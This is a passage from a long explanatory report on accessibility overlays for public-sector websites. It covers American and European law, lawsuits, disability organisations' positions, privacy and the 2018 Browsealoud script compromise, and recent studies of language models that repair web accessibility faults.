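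The rule also allows "equivalent facilitation", which lets a public body use a different method from the one in the rule if the result is at least substantially as accessible and usable. To justify an overlay with this provision, the public body would have to demonstrate that it meets that standard, and there seems to be no published comparison showing that disabled people do as well with an overlay as on a properly built page. The department also rejected a proposal to count telephone support as equivalent, because calls take longer, offer less privacy and don't work for everyone.

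Under the rule, a public body can still comply despite a fault on its site if it proves that the fault barely affects disabled people's ability to use the site with similar speed, privacy, independence and ease. An overlay might help by fixing minor faults, but a date field that a keyboard user can't fill in would not count as minor.

A very small town may also be able to show that full conformance would be an undue financial and administrative burden. The head of the town government, or someone acting for them, must consider all the resources available for the service and put the reasons in writing. Even then, the town must give disabled people as much access as it can. An overlay could conceivably be part of that effort if it helped the residents who use the site. This is probably the strongest legal case for an overlay, but the town would have to admit that its website doesn't conform.

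### Blocked scripts, outside systems and PDFs

When an overlay's script doesn't run, the visitor gets the original page with all its faults. The visitor's privacy software or a workplace network may block the script, or the vendor's server may be down.

A page that relies on a vendor's script for accessibility may still conform to WCAG. WCAG 1, from 1999, required pages to work with scripts switched off, but WCAG 2 doesn't. A public body could therefore argue that its page conforms in any normal browser. It would find it harder to answer a blind resident who couldn't renew a permit because the vendor's server had failed, since the resident could complain of being denied the service itself.

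Outside systems are a more serious problem. Many public bodies use a contractor's website for bookings or payments, and their own overlay doesn't run there. A faulty payment page on that site makes the whole process fail WCAG. In the FTC's case against accessiBe, two commissioners left open who is responsible for outside domains. The Justice Department's rule mostly settles this for public bodies, because it covers content they offer through contracts. The counties told the government that they may struggle to make contractors conform. A public body can reduce that risk by requiring conformance in the contract and testing the system before it pays.

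PDFs are an even clearer case, because the overlay's script doesn't run inside them. Both American rules exempt many documents that were online before the deadline, but not those people currently use to apply for or take part in a service. An old newsletter might be exempt, but a benefit claim form still in use is not. A leaflet the hospital publishes after its deadline must also be accessible, however well the overlay repairs the page that links to it.

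The high cost of repairing documents may explain some of the appeal of a cheap script. The National League of Cities reported quotes of $10,000 to $20,000 for one-off repairs to PDFs and websites, and estimates of up to $70,000 a year. A city of about 275,000 people expected to need 1,300 staff hours for training, audits and oversight, roughly 32 weeks of full-time work for one person.

### European and British law

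The European Union's Web Accessibility Directive of 2016 requires public bodies to make their websites and apps accessible. These bodies must also publish an accessibility statement that lists what is not accessible, and give people a way to report problems. Each member state monitors its public bodies by testing a sample of sites.

A website that meets the European standard EN 301 549 is presumed to meet the directive's accessibility requirements. The version of the standard that the European Commission recognised in 2021 includes WCAG 2.1's level A and AA criteria for web pages, as well as requirements for documents and apps. So even if an overlay brought a page up to level AA, the public body would still have to deal with any inaccessible documents and apps.

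The European Accessibility Act is a separate law, mainly for businesses. Since 28 June 2025 it has applied to services such as online shops, consumer banking, e-books and passenger transport. It can also apply to a public body that provides one of these services, such as a city transport company that sells tickets online. The Web Accessibility Directive covers a council's ordinary pages.

The Commission has called it unrealistic to claim that a website can become fully compliant without manual work, since no automated tool covers all the WCAG criteria. This opinion about the technology does not ban overlays, so a public body could use one and do the manual work as well.

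BFIT-Bund, which monitors the German federal government's websites, and its counterparts in the German states took a similar position in a joint assessment. *Positionspapier Barrierefreiheit-Overlays* (2025), published by German UPA, an association of usability professionals, quotes their view that an overlay does not necessarily make a website accessible in the legal sense.

Eye-Able, a German vendor, quotes a more favorable sentence from the same assessment: overlays can improve existing accessibility, for example by meeting additional criteria at level AAA. The two quotations don't conflict. A panel that raises the contrast ratio of text from 4.54 to 7 takes it from AA to AAA, which some visitors will appreciate. But a form field without a label still fails at level A, however high the contrast.

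Eye-Able agrees that its product is mainly useful for extending a website that is already accessible, which is a much more modest promise than conformance from one line of code. The product is an overlay under the wider definition because it changes the page in the browser. Eye-Able argues that it isn't one and stresses that the company adapts every installation to the website by hand.

On data protection, German UPA points out that many overlays load their scripts from outside companies and that websites have to account for these connections in their privacy notices. If a website waits for consent before it loads the overlay, a blind visitor has to use the consent banner without the overlay's help. If the banner's buttons have no labels that a screen reader can read, the visitor may never reach the repaired page.

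Britain's 2018 regulations implemented the EU directive and remained in force after Brexit. Like the directive, they require public bodies to meet a standard and to report honestly on how far they meet it, so installing an overlay does not exempt a British council. An accessibility statement that claimed full conformance based on an overlay's own score could be inaccurate.

### Lawsuits over websites with overlays

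The best-known American lawsuit of this kind is *Murphy v. Eyebobs, LLC*, against an online glasses seller that had accessiBe's overlay on its website. Anthony Hammond Murphy, a legally blind man from Erie, Pennsylvania, filed it on 7 January 2021. He alleged that the site did not work with his screen readers, JAWS on a computer and VoiceOver on an iPhone, and asked the court to order the company to make it accessible. Eyebobs later settled, so the court never decided whether the overlay had met the company's legal duties.

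The case shows that an overlay doesn't prevent a lawsuit, but the case isn't a precedent for public bodies. Murphy sued under Title III of the ADA, which covers businesses and has no technical standard for websites, so his lawyers had to argue from general duties of equal access and effective communication. If the rule remains in its present form, someone who sues a large county after April 2027 could point to a specific WCAG criterion that the county's website fails.

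Courts often decide Title III cases on grounds unrelated to the website's accessibility. Nakata describes a blind man who sued a leather-goods shop and lost because the judge didn't believe he intended to return to the site. He had wanted Brazilian leather, which the shop had never sold. In another case, a court in Pennsylvania dismissed a claim against GoDaddy because the company has no physical premises that would make it a "public accommodation". So a vendor that counts dismissals as wins may be counting cases in which nobody assessed the overlay.

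UsableNet, which sells accessibility services, counted more than 1,000 lawsuits in 2024 against businesses that had overlays. This contradicts the old promise that an overlay protects its owner from being sued. It doesn't establish that overlays attract lawsuits, though critics often cite it as evidence that they do. Businesses may buy an overlay because they have already received a legal threat, and the kinds of business that are sued most may also buy the most overlays. A fair comparison would measure how often similar businesses with and without overlays are sued.

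Recent lawsuits mostly concern shops. The *October 2026 website accessibility lawsuit report* (2026), from the trade site Accessibility.com, counts 160 federal cases that month. Of the 92 complaints it examined closely, 69% involved retail and consumer goods, and 97% came from people who had sued before. Plaintiffs who file many suits may not look closely at whether a site has an overlay. In his complaint, Murphy mentions an earlier suit in which he made identical claims against another company.

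Public bodies face fewer of these cases, but residents can sue them directly under Title II. A court can order the body to fix its website and pay the plaintiff's legal fees. The plaintiff may not have to be a resident. In 2019 a federal court in Florida let a person who planned to move to the town of Juno Beach proceed with a case against the town over its website.

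## What do disability groups, public bodies and vendors advise, and which arguments hold?

Disability organisations and public bodies mostly advise against relying on an overlay, and some vendors now agree that one can't replace repairs to the site itself. They still disagree about whether an overlay is worth having until the site is repaired, or as an extra afterwards. The best argument for overlays is that they could help people who have no assistive tools of their own, but this is largely untested. The security objection has the clearest evidence, because in 2018 attackers used a read-aloud script to reach visitors to more than 4,000 websites.

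### What disability organisations decided

Critics of overlays often cite the National Federation of the Blind, an American membership organisation, but its position is more qualified than theirs. In a resolution of 10 July 2021, the National Federation of the Blind (2021) accepted that overlays "may help to make certain parts of a website nonvisually accessible", though they can't guarantee full access. An overlay might describe a picture as two people in front of a building, for example, when a reader needs to know that Sarah and George are standing outside Macy's. The members condemned the vendors' advertising rather than the technology. They also demanded that users be able to:

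- know that a website has an overlay
- tell whether it is on or off
- switch it on or off
- adjust it with fully accessible controls
- find out how to contact the vendor.

Blind people had been hearing prompts to press Alt+1 or Alt+0 for a "screen reader mode", without being told whose overlay it was or how to turn it off. A public body could check a product against these five demands in a few minutes with a keyboard and a screen reader.

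The same convention passed a much harsher resolution about accessiBe. The federation had accepted the company as a convention sponsor, but the board revoked the sponsorship on 22 June 2021, accusing accessiBe of "scornfully" dismissing blind people's concerns. Most of the board's complaints were about the company's conduct and marketing, so they provide little evidence of how well the product worked.

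The American Council of the Blind took a similar position that year: it welcomes innovation but doesn't support a separate experience for people who use assistive technology (*Summary of 2021 Resolutions*, 2021). A "screen reader mode" comes close to being a separate experience. The American Foundation for the Blind went further in 2022, when its Talent Lab strongly recommended against using any third-party script to repair a site's accessibility.

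The main European statement is the 2023 *Joint statement on accessibility overlays* from the European Disability Forum, which represents disabled people's organisations, and the International Association of Accessibility Professionals (IAAP). The two organisations accept that some panel functions help some people but call most of them redundant. They describe automatic repair as "not always reliable" and warn that it can interfere with assistive technology. They also say that nobody should add a technology to a website if it is likely to prevent access for some users. Taken literally, that would rule out an overlay that helped a hundred visitors but shut out one. This is a judgement about fairness that no test could settle, but a public body has more reason than a shop to accept it because it owes its services to every resident.

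IAAP signed even though its members include overlay vendors, as Illinois DoIT points out. The association had already published its own *Overlay Position and Recommendations* (2022) after surveying 609 people. Of these, 90% had seen false claims in overlay companies' advertising. But 93% had never used an overlay on their own website, so the survey is evidence about marketing rather than performance.

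### What public bodies and the Overlay Fact Sheet advise

Illinois DoIT advises state agencies against overlays for now, but says they "may eventually become effective and reputable tools". Better test results could therefore change its advice.

Ireland's health service, the HSE, tells its staff not to rely on overlays because they leave the site's code unrepaired, may slow the page down and sometimes have controls that disabled people can't use. Its weakest objection is that the vendors are often based outside the EU and follow different accessibility standards. American vendors advertise conformance with WCAG 2.1 at level AA, which the European standard also includes, and one vendor, Eye-Able, is German. A vendor's location matters more for where visitors' data goes than for accessibility standards.

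Carleton University in Canada considered buying an overlay. It changed its mind after a 2021 online conference where one speaker after another warned against overlays, many from their own experience as disabled web users. The University of Iowa tells its website managers to avoid overlays, and describes the changes these tools make as a temporary "best guess".

The Overlay Fact Sheet has more than a thousand signatories, according to Vale.Rocks' *Stay Away From Accessibility Overlays*. Many are accessibility professionals, whose work competes with overlays. Even so, the fact sheet, as republished by Rareview, acknowledges that scripts can repair "a non-trivial array of accessibility problems". It discourages website owners from using an overlay as a long-term solution, a milder position than its reputation suggests.

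### The case that defenders make

The most careful defence of changing pages after delivery is a report from the W3C community group Accessibility at the Edge. W3C hosts the group but notes that such groups don't necessarily represent the views of its members or staff. Vendors took part in the work, and in October 2025, Sajka (2025) sent the group a rewritten passage on overlays, with copies to people at UserWay, UsableNet and AudioEye. These connections justify some scepticism, but the report's low ratings for automatic keyboard repair don't favour the vendors.

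The group argues that an owner can't always change the source code, and that different visitors need different versions of a page. Its 2025 report for W3C gives several legitimate uses. For example, if marketing staff add pictures without alt text, a specialist can write the descriptions later for a script to deliver. A third party can add audio description to a video to suit a particular audience, since students of set design need a different description from people watching for entertainment. In both examples, a person writes the descriptions and the software only delivers them.

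The W3C Community Group's report covers techniques that need no extra button or panel on the screen, so it isn't a defence of the settings panels that vendors sell. The group finds "no particular benefit" in enlarging the pointer or making links more visible after delivery. In an earlier draft, it also acknowledged that poorly designed overlays can make access worse.

In *Web Accessibility and Layered Approaches*, Shaffer and Simoneaux, disability rights lawyers who also advise technology companies in this field, argue that people could never repair all of America's inaccessible websites by hand. They say there are over 350 million American websites, of which only around 2% are accessible. Their argument may be true of the web as a whole, but a town has to repair only its own site, so staff shortages are a better argument for a town.

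Their other argument, that manual repair and many overlays both overlook people with cognitive disabilities, deserves more attention. They estimate that 38% of disabled people have an intellectual, developmental or other cognitive disability, compared with about 10% who are blind. The user studies also overlooked this larger group, so they can't show that overlays fail these people, but there is no good evidence that overlays help them either.

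Vendors also claim less for their tools than they used to. accessiBe now writes that a solid accessibility programme "doesn't stop at this layer" and also needs source code repairs and human judgement. Recite Me accepts overlays only as a "temporary bandaid". It doesn't count its own toolbar as an overlay, although the toolbar also changes the page in the browser.

### Is a partial repair better than none?

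This depends on what the visitor is trying to do. Suppose a benefit form has five faults, any one of which would stop a blind claimant, and an overlay has a 70% chance of repairing each. If the chances are independent, the probability that it repairs all five is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

so the form would still defeat the claimant about five times out of six. If the same five faults were on five separate news pages, the overlay would make three or four of the pages usable on average. Partial repair is therefore worth much more on pages that people only read than on forms they have to complete.

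The argument also depends on the overlay doing no damage. In Roselli's before-and-after test of accessiBe's overlay, axe's count of violations rose from 4 to 12 and ARC Toolkit's from 19 to 38, while WAVE's did not rise. Roselli suspected that the overlay was interfering with WAVE. Roselli, who opposes overlays, chose the one page tested, so the result shows that an overlay can add faults but not how often it does.

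OZeWAI, an Australian accessibility group, quotes a traveller who says he came within minutes of being refused re-entry to his home country because an overlay made a required online form unusable. He was sure the form would have worked without the overlay. His account alone can't establish the cause, but it shows how a single failure on a government website could do serious harm, even if overlays improve access on average.

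On present evidence, the claim that partial repair is better than none holds for only some pages. A public body would have to test the overlay on its own forms to find out whether it holds for them.

### Does it buy time, or remove the pressure to repair the site?

Lewis (2021), writing for the National Federation of the Blind in *Overreliance on Overlays is Counter to Enculturation of Accessibility*, gives the best-known version of the argument for temporary use. Lewis compares an overlay to a tourniquet, which can help until proper treatment arrives but does harm if misused. Silktide also accepts that a script can be a "temporary bridge" when bureaucracy delays repairs, and notes that some organisations have no access to the underlying code.

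The comparison holds only if the owner goes on to fix the site, and critics say that owners stop at the overlay. The European Disability Forum reports that many public and private services use overlays "instead of fixing their website", but doesn't give a number. OZeWAI's list of reasons for buying an overlay includes legal protection, low cost and an accessibility badge, all of which would appeal to an owner who wanted the matter closed. The dermatology practice that sued accessiBe stopped looking for faults after a scan rated its site "Compliant". But some owners were under no pressure to fix their sites and would have done nothing even without an overlay.

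No published study seems to have followed websites for several years after they installed an overlay to see whether the source code improved, so both sides are relying on judgement. Lewis points out that staff learn nothing from an overlay and that it leaves a small organisation dependent on the vendor if the fees go up. Egger's comparison of three overlays partly supports this, since by OZeWAI's account the tools gave website owners little guidance on making changes themselves.

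A public body has a much stronger case for using an overlay temporarily if it sets a date for the real repair and funds it. A hospital that will replace its booking system in six months can reasonably have someone write the missing labels now and add them with a script. Without a date or a budget for the new system, the hospital would have no good reason to call the overlay temporary.

### People without tools of their own

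Defenders say a panel helps people who have no assistive technology, don't know their computer's settings or are using a library computer. The user studies support this a little. For example, one participant would try an overlay on a hotel computer.

Carleton's test of a read-aloud function shows how these people's needs differ from those of screen reader users. On a medical centre's website, the fastest setting read 264 words a minute, whereas many experienced screen reader users listen at 800 or more. A blind person would find the fastest setting painfully slow, but it is comfortable for someone who wants a page read out while getting dressed, to use Carleton's example.

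The European Disability Forum and IAAP reply that it would be "far more efficient" to tell people about the features they already have. They cite no comparison to support this, though it seems sensible. Someone using a library computer can usually enlarge a page by pressing Ctrl and the plus key, if they know the shortcut. A council could print these instructions next to the computer or put them on its website at almost no cost, and they would help people on other sites too.

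Not every setting helps the people it is for. Many panels offer a dyslexia font, but the advocacy group Understood, quoted by Carleton, says researchers haven't found that such fonts help people read faster or with fewer mistakes. The argument for larger text is better, but it rests more on plausibility than on evidence.

### Adjusting every site separately

The objection that disabled people must choose their settings again on each website is largely factual. Carleton found an overlay on the website of the New School's architecture department in New York but not on the university's other sites. A student who enlarged the text there would lose that setting when they followed a link to admissions or student loans. How much this matters is partly a judgement, but most participants in Kubesch's study preferred settings that apply everywhere.

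Some products carry the settings from site to site, which removes the inconvenience but creates a privacy problem. The W3C Community Group's draft suggests exploring a standard, privacy-preserving profile that people could use across browsers and devices. The profile would belong to the user and wouldn't depend on which overlay a website had bought.

### What a profile can reveal about a visitor

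When a patient chooses the "blind" profile on a fertility clinic's website, the script may keep that choice in the browser or send it to the vendor. If it sends the choice, the vendor's server also receives the patient's IP address, which identifies the internet connection, and usually the address of the page. One log entry could then link a household to both blindness and the fertility clinic.

Some choices reveal much more about a visitor's disability than others. Suppose 1% of visitors are blind and half of them choose the blind profile, while 0.1% of other visitors click it out of curiosity. Out of 100,000 visitors, 500 blind people and 99 others would choose it, so about 83% of the people using that profile would be blind. Now suppose 3% of visitors have low vision and half of them enlarge the text, as do 10% of all other visitors. Only about 13% of the people who enlarge the text would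 have low vision.

The European Disability Forum and IAAP object that some overlays detect assistive technology automatically, which is a particular problem if people can't opt out. According to Designsensory's *Are accessibility overlays a fix or a flop?*, the Overlay Fact Sheet says that people typically can't opt out.

Disabled people also face some of this risk on sites without overlays. *Unintended Privacy Risks of Using Assistive Technology on Web Applications* describes how blind people who move through a page with a screen reader can unintentionally cause advertisements to share data. Government websites usually carry few advertisements, so an overlay could be the larger risk there. Olejnik, a privacy researcher, argues that signals that clearly indicate a disability need more care than ordinary data about mouse movements.

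The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats information about a disability as special category data, which is subject to stricter rules, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP explains. An organisation needs a legal basis under Article 6 to process any personal data, and for special category data it must also meet a condition in Article 9, such as explicit consent. Whether Article 9 applies to an overlay therefore depends largely on whether the overlay transmits or stores anything that reveals a disability.

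Vendors generally say that it doesn't. *Check your score*, from AccessiWay, which distributes accessiBe's widget, says that activating the widget transmits the visitor's IP address, and justifies this under Article 6 as part of a service the visitor requested. That justification would not be enough on its own if the data also revealed a "blind" profile. AllAccessible, another vendor, says it doesn't process special category data. In 2021 UserWay advertised that it did not track types of user or identify disabled people, and Roselli included this claim on a slide of overlay "white lies".

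accessiBe's general terms are broader. In accessiBe's *Privacy Notice*, the company says it uses personal information to provide, improve and protect its services, and stores it in the United States, the EU, Britain and Australia. It may also share information with affiliated companies, or when the business changes hands. Such sales do happen in this industry, as UserWay's change of owner in 2024 shows.

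Roselli (2022), in *FTC, Commercial Surveillance, and Overlays*, writes that many technically experienced disabled people fear that vendors could combine their browsing history with other records and sell their disability status. There seems to be no documented case of an overlay vendor doing this, but people can't easily check, and some install browser extensions that block overlays. W3C's community group acknowledges that personalised pages can disclose private information, but it doesn't answer the objection because the rest of its report assumes that other technology protects privacy.

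A public body can test part of a vendor's claim before signing a contract. Its developers can select each profile and check what data the browser sends. They can't see what the vendor does with the data afterwards, so the contract has to cover that.

### The Browsealoud incident

On 11 February 2018, attackers altered a script in Browsealoud, a read-aloud tool from the British company Texthelp. They added code from a service called Coinhive, which made visitors' computers mine the cryptocurrency Monero by doing long calculations that earned the attackers small payments. Browsealoud kept working, as Report URI's *The ICO Cryptojacking Attack* notes, so nothing on the page looked different.

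The altered script reached 4,275 websites. They included the US courts' website, according to Fortune (2018). In Britain, they included the websites of the Student Loans Company, Barnsley Hospital and the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, according to Privacy International's *Cryptocurrency miners hijack UK government websites*. All these sites loaded the same file from Texthelp, so the attackers didn't have to break into any of them.

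The security researcher Scott Helme traced the attack after a friend's antivirus program gave a warning on the regulator's website. Helme says in *5 years on* that this was about three hours after the attack began. Texthelp's chief technology officer told Threatpost that the company's own automated tests had detected the altered file, that the attack lasted four hours and that no customer data was lost. Texthelp took Browsealoud offline, which removed it from all its customers' sites at once. People who relied on it had no read-aloud function for the next few days.

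The actual harm was small. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre said that visitors' devices may have run more slowly while an affected page was open, but that their data was not at risk. Britain's agency of the same name also saw nothing to suggest that the public was in danger (*NCSC statement*, 2018).

Helme thinks this was luck. The same access would have let the attackers record what people typed, as Helme demonstrated for a BBC programme. Helme's company sells protection against such attacks, but the danger comes from how the web works. A browser can't distinguish a vendor's script from an attacker's if both come from the same address. Any third-party script carries this risk, but site owners typically install an overlay on every page, including those with forms, which they don't do with many other scripts.

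### Safeguards against a compromised script

Two browser features could have stopped the attack, according to Helme. With subresource integrity, the website's owner adds a digital fingerprint of the script to the line of code that loads it. The browser calculates the fingerprint of the file it receives and runs the file only if the two match. With a content security policy, the owner lists the addresses from which a page may load scripts and to which it may send data, and the browser blocks all others, which would have included Coinhive's.

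Subresource integrity is awkward for overlays because vendors like to update their scripts without asking customers. Every update changes the fingerprint, so the vendor has to keep each version at a fixed address and the customer has to approve the next one. Texthelp resisted this arrangement after the attack. From about mid-2020, its first script fetched the main script's fingerprint from Texthelp's own server. Helme points out that this gives no protection, since an attacker who controls the server can change both the script and the fingerprint.

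The same weakness affects any overlay that downloads its repairs after it starts, because a fingerprint on the first file doesn't cover what that file fetches later. A content security policy has limits too, because it has to allow the vendor's own address. An attacker who has taken over the vendor's server could use it to send malicious code and collect stolen data.

A public body is safer if it hosts a fixed copy of the overlay's script on its own server, reviews each new version and blocks the script from fetching further code. If an overlay can't work this way, the public body has to keep trusting the vendor. It can still limit the potential damage by keeping the overlay off pages where people log in or enter medical and financial details, but those pages then have to be accessible without it.

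## Would newer AI repair websites better?

Newer AI repairs websites better, at least where software can check whether a fault has been fixed. In the largest of the recent tests, a language model working on websites' source code removed about three-quarters of the faults that a checker had found. But many of the problems with overlays come from how they work, and a better model would not solve them. An overlay's script can't run inside a PDF or on another company's booking system, and visitors receive its changes before anyone has reviewed them.

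How much newer AI helps therefore depends largely on where it is used. It can change the page in the visitor's browser, as an overlay does, propose source code changes for a developer to review before publication, or help a disabled person use the page without changing it. The studies of 2025 and 2026 tested research tools of these kinds, not commercial overlays, so they can't show whether accessiBe's December 2024 engine or any later product works better than the versions earlier researchers tested.

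### Repair in the browser

Wanscher and colleagues came closest to testing an overlay. Their browser extension improved 24 pages and made 20 worse. It reads the page's style sheets, which set colours, fonts and spacing. It then selects the most influential rules, up to about 20,000 characters, and uses a language model to write extra rules, which it adds on top. The user can remove the added rules at any time.

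The researchers tried six small models that run on a home computer, so that nobody else would see which pages a person visited. One model never produced a usable style sheet in 20 trials. The other five mostly improved font size and line height, which a single rule can set for a whole page. Their changes to contrast did as much harm as good, because the models received only the style rules, not the finished page. For example, a rule that darkens every link to suit a white background could make the links in a dark footer unreadable. No trial removed more than two violations from a page. The worst trial added four, on a website known for good accessibility.

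One person scored all the pages by hand, and the researchers could not recruit disabled participants in time. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, and a larger model that could see a screenshot might avoid many of these mistakes. The study is good evidence against letting small models change pages unchecked, but it doesn't rule out repair in the browser.

### Repair of the source code

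The results are much better when the AI works on the source code. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 60 real web projects from GitHub, where developers share code, for *A11YRepair*. IBM's accessibility checker found 8,886 violations on the projects' 147 pages. The researchers' tool groups violations that probably share a cause, finds the files responsible and asks a language model for one coordinated change.

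The grouping prevents repairs from clashing. In one example, three icons had no names in the code. A model that handled them one at a time named two in one file and the third in another, and the names no longer matched the words on the screen. People who control a computer by speech say the words they see, so a mismatch can stop their commands from working.

With o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, the tool achieved a net reduction in violations of 76.8%, at a cost of about two cents per violation. It removed roughly 7,500 of the original violations and added 679 new ones, or one for every 11 it removed, which left about 2,060 in total.

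Huang and colleagues then offered repairs to the maintainers of such projects, one per project. Maintainers accepted 61, including at projects run by Google, Microsoft and Facebook. The researchers don't say how many they offered, so the acceptance rate is unknown. One maintainer refused a repair because they preferred the weaker contrast. The maintainers could read each change before any visitor received it, but they were judging whether the code was acceptable, and no disabled person tried the repaired pages.

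Fixing the source code can also help more than one website. One fault on the site of Ant Design, a popular set of interface components, came from a component that belonged to another project. The researchers fixed it in that project, so other websites that use the component can get the fix too.

Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair*. They gave 308 faulty web pages to the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and compared the pages before and after with the checker axe-core. The model improved 80.2% of the pages but removed every detected violation from only 25.7%, which is the relevant figure for an owner who needs the site to conform.

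The model also changed the structure of about 30% of the pages more than the researchers considered safe. Some repairs added faulty ARIA. On several pages, the new code hid a section from screen readers but left its buttons reachable by keyboard, so a blind visitor could land on a button that their screen reader didn't announce. On one page of the news site Ars Technica, the number of faults rose from 17 to 24. Nobody reviewed the repairs before axe-core scored them, and a developer might have rejected the worst ones.

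AI can also introduce errors into new pages. Wanscher and colleagues point out that WebAIM's 2026 survey lists AI-assisted coding as a likely reason for that year's rise in errors. Pages written with AI need the same review before publication as pages repaired with it.

### A better model or a better procedure?

Huang and colleagues tried their tool with several models on ten of the projects, which had 2,622 violations between them:

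| Model | Net reduction in violations | New violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.5% | 461 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 171 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 157 |
| o4-mini | 78.2% | 172 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.6% | 101 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 80.6% | 125 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.6% | 322 |

The weakest model did much worse than the rest, which were within about five points of each other. Stronger models have come out since, so reductions above 80% may be possible. Net reduction alone isn't enough for choosing a model, because Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash (the last two rows) had the same net reduction, but Kimi K2.5 added more than twice as many new violations.

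Rechecking the pages and returning the remaining faults to the model helped more than switching to a newer model. After three rounds with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reduction rose from 75.4% to 87.5%, and new violations fell from 171 to 55.

In *AccessGuru*, Fathallah, Hernández and Staab (2025) found that a small model with a better repair procedure outperformed a large model without it. They tested GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral-7B on 250 violations of kinds that software can detect, weighting each by its severity. With the best of the older ways of prompting, GPT-4 reduced the total severity by 50% and Mistral-7B by 13%. The researchers' own procedure gives the model details such as the exact colours involved, checks its answer and, if the fault is still there, prompts it once more with an explanation. With this procedure, GPT-4 reduced the total severity by 84% and Mistral-7B by 82%.

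Letting a model retry a failed repair doesn't always help. Oyelayo and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5 up to three attempts at each page. Only 2% of the pages passed on the second attempt, and 31% still failed after the third. The extra attempts raised the cost by 52% without improving the repairs. The researchers suspect that their feedback was too general and that naming the exact element at fault would have helped.

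These results suggest that wrong labels and clumsy ARIA are partly due to older AI, but that the repair procedure matters at least as much. The repairs were made outside the visitor's browser, where there is time for several attempts. An overlay vendor could also make such repairs in advance and store them, but would still have to handle content that changes after the page loads.

### Checking a repair before keeping it

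After the poor results of their extension, Wanscher and colleagues built a system that checks each change before the user gets it:

1. Software checks the page and lists its violations.
2. A language model proposes a change.
3. The software applies the change to the page.
4. The software checks the page again.
5. If the total has fallen and no new kind of violation has appeared, the software keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes the change and asks for another, up to three attempts in all.

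The researchers tested the system on 42 purpose-built pages in English, Danish and German, 30 of which had planted faults. The system found all 57 faults, rejected all 126 harmful changes and accepted the correct repairs. The researchers had prepared both the harmful and the correct changes, without using a language model in the test. The results show that the system can tell good changes from bad ones when the fault is one it checks for. It is still unknown how many good repairs a real model would propose.

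The hospital booking page from earlier in this account shows what such a system would miss if it covered the whole page and relied on an ordinary checker:

| Proposed change | Second check | Result for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Darken the grey instructions to #767676 | One fault fewer, so the change stays | Readable text |
| Darken all text, including white text on a dark banner | New contrast faults, so the software undoes it | The original page |
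| Describe the entrance as "brick building with glass doors" | One fault fewer, so the change stays | No help in finding the step-free entrance |
| Name the appointment field "Date of birth" | One fault fewer, so the change stays | The wrong date in the form |
| Delete the photograph | One fault fewer, so the change stays | No photograph at all |

The last row describes a real risk. Fathallah and colleagues found that the older prompting methods sometimes removed a faulty element instead of repairing it. Given code with 16 elements, a model might return only nine. Comparing the page's structure before and after, as Oyelayo and colleagues did, would catch such a deletion.

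Wrong but fluent text is harder to catch, because somebody has to judge what it means. Fathallah and colleagues asked two people with accessibility experience to review GPT-4's repairs to 55 faults of meaning, such as alt text that was just "image". They judged that it had fixed 53 of them, which suggests that current models write much better labels than the overlays in earlier tests did. But only six of the faults concerned alt text, while 18 concerned the language stated in the code, which is easier to get right. GPT-4's wording was also less like that of human developers when a link led to a file, probably because it couldn't open the file. Similarly, a better model would still have to guess the purpose of the entrance photograph.

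Huang and colleagues checked their final repairs by hand and found six cases of damage that the automated checker had missed. In five of these, a change to improve contrast had altered colours that carried meaning, such as the colour marking the active menu item. Six is few compared with more than 2,000 repairs, but the researchers were reviewing their own tool.

Better checkers could also reduce the problem. In *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents one WCAG criterion each and tools to operate the page and read its code. The agents found 67 of 78 faults (86%) that professional auditors had reported on academic websites, compared with 36% for axe-core. They also found nine of ten keyboard faults that both axe-core and a model without those tools had missed. If repairs introduce the same mix of faults as these websites had, a system that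 relies on axe-core would miss nearly two-thirds of them.

However, only 56% of the agents' findings matched the auditors' reports, compared with 90% of axe-core's. Some of the agents' other findings may have been real faults that the auditors didn't list, but a system that relied on the agents would still undo some good repairs.

*A11yLTLNav* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026) had fewer false alarms without using a language model during the tests. The software presses keys at random and checks fixed rules about what should happen next. For example, when a dialog box opens, the keyboard focus has to move into it. On 31 imitation websites, the software reported 309 faults, and the researchers confirmed 274 (89%). Neither tool repairs anything, but a repair system could run such checks before it keeps a change to a menu or a calendar.

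### A proposal for hospital websites

*Concept of an AI-Based System for Enhancing the Accessibility of Hospital Websites* (Rejer and Krok, 2025) proposes a system that would combine automatic accessibility checks and repairs. Nobody appears to have built it. The paper reports no prototype or test, so its claim that the system could significantly improve hospital websites is a prediction.

In the design, existing checkers look for WCAG faults while AI models imitate patients booking appointments or looking for a doctor. The system then sorts the problems into two lists. Fixed rules deal with the standard faults, and AI proposes repairs for problems such as unclear button names, missing image descriptions and difficult medical language. A hospital administrator approves or changes the AI's proposals. The system then checks the site again and repeats the cycle until it finds nothing more to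 repair.

Unlike an overlay, this system would change the website itself, and at first a person would approve what the AI had written. But Rejer and Krok also want administrators to be able to switch to full automation once the system works well enough. Patients would then get new descriptions of medical diagrams that nobody had checked. The paper doesn't give an error rate at which the switch would be safe.

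The design also uses the same image model, CLIP, to help write descriptions and to check whether they fit the picture. If CLIP mistakes one organ for another, the wrong description may well pass the check in the next round. One of the fixed rules resembles AudioEye's rule for closing gaps in heading levels and could cause the same confusion.

The paper's example of simpler language shows why a person should stay involved. In the original text, a patient has a lung disease with low oxygen and "hypokalemia" (too little potassium). In the simplified version, the patient needs "potassium equalization", which is hardly plainer, and the reader can no longer tell whether the potassium is too high or too low.

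### An assistant that the user controls

None of these repair studies had disabled people try the results. The American Foundation for the Blind says tools able to repair everything may arrive sooner than people expect, but insists in *Missing a Human Touch* (2025) that disabled people must take part in every step of their development. Disabled people tested only one of the recent systems discussed here, and it takes a different approach that doesn't involve repairing websites.

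*From Struggle to Success* describes AskEase, an assistant that researchers at Microsoft and Fudan University built as an add-on for the screen reader NVDA. Three blind people helped shape the design. A user who gets stuck presses a shortcut and asks a question. AskEase sends GPT-5 a screenshot with the current element marked, along with information from the screen reader, and replies with numbered keyboard steps that the user can follow without leaving the program they are working in. If a step doesn't work, AskEase can also look at which keys the user pressed and what the screen reader said.

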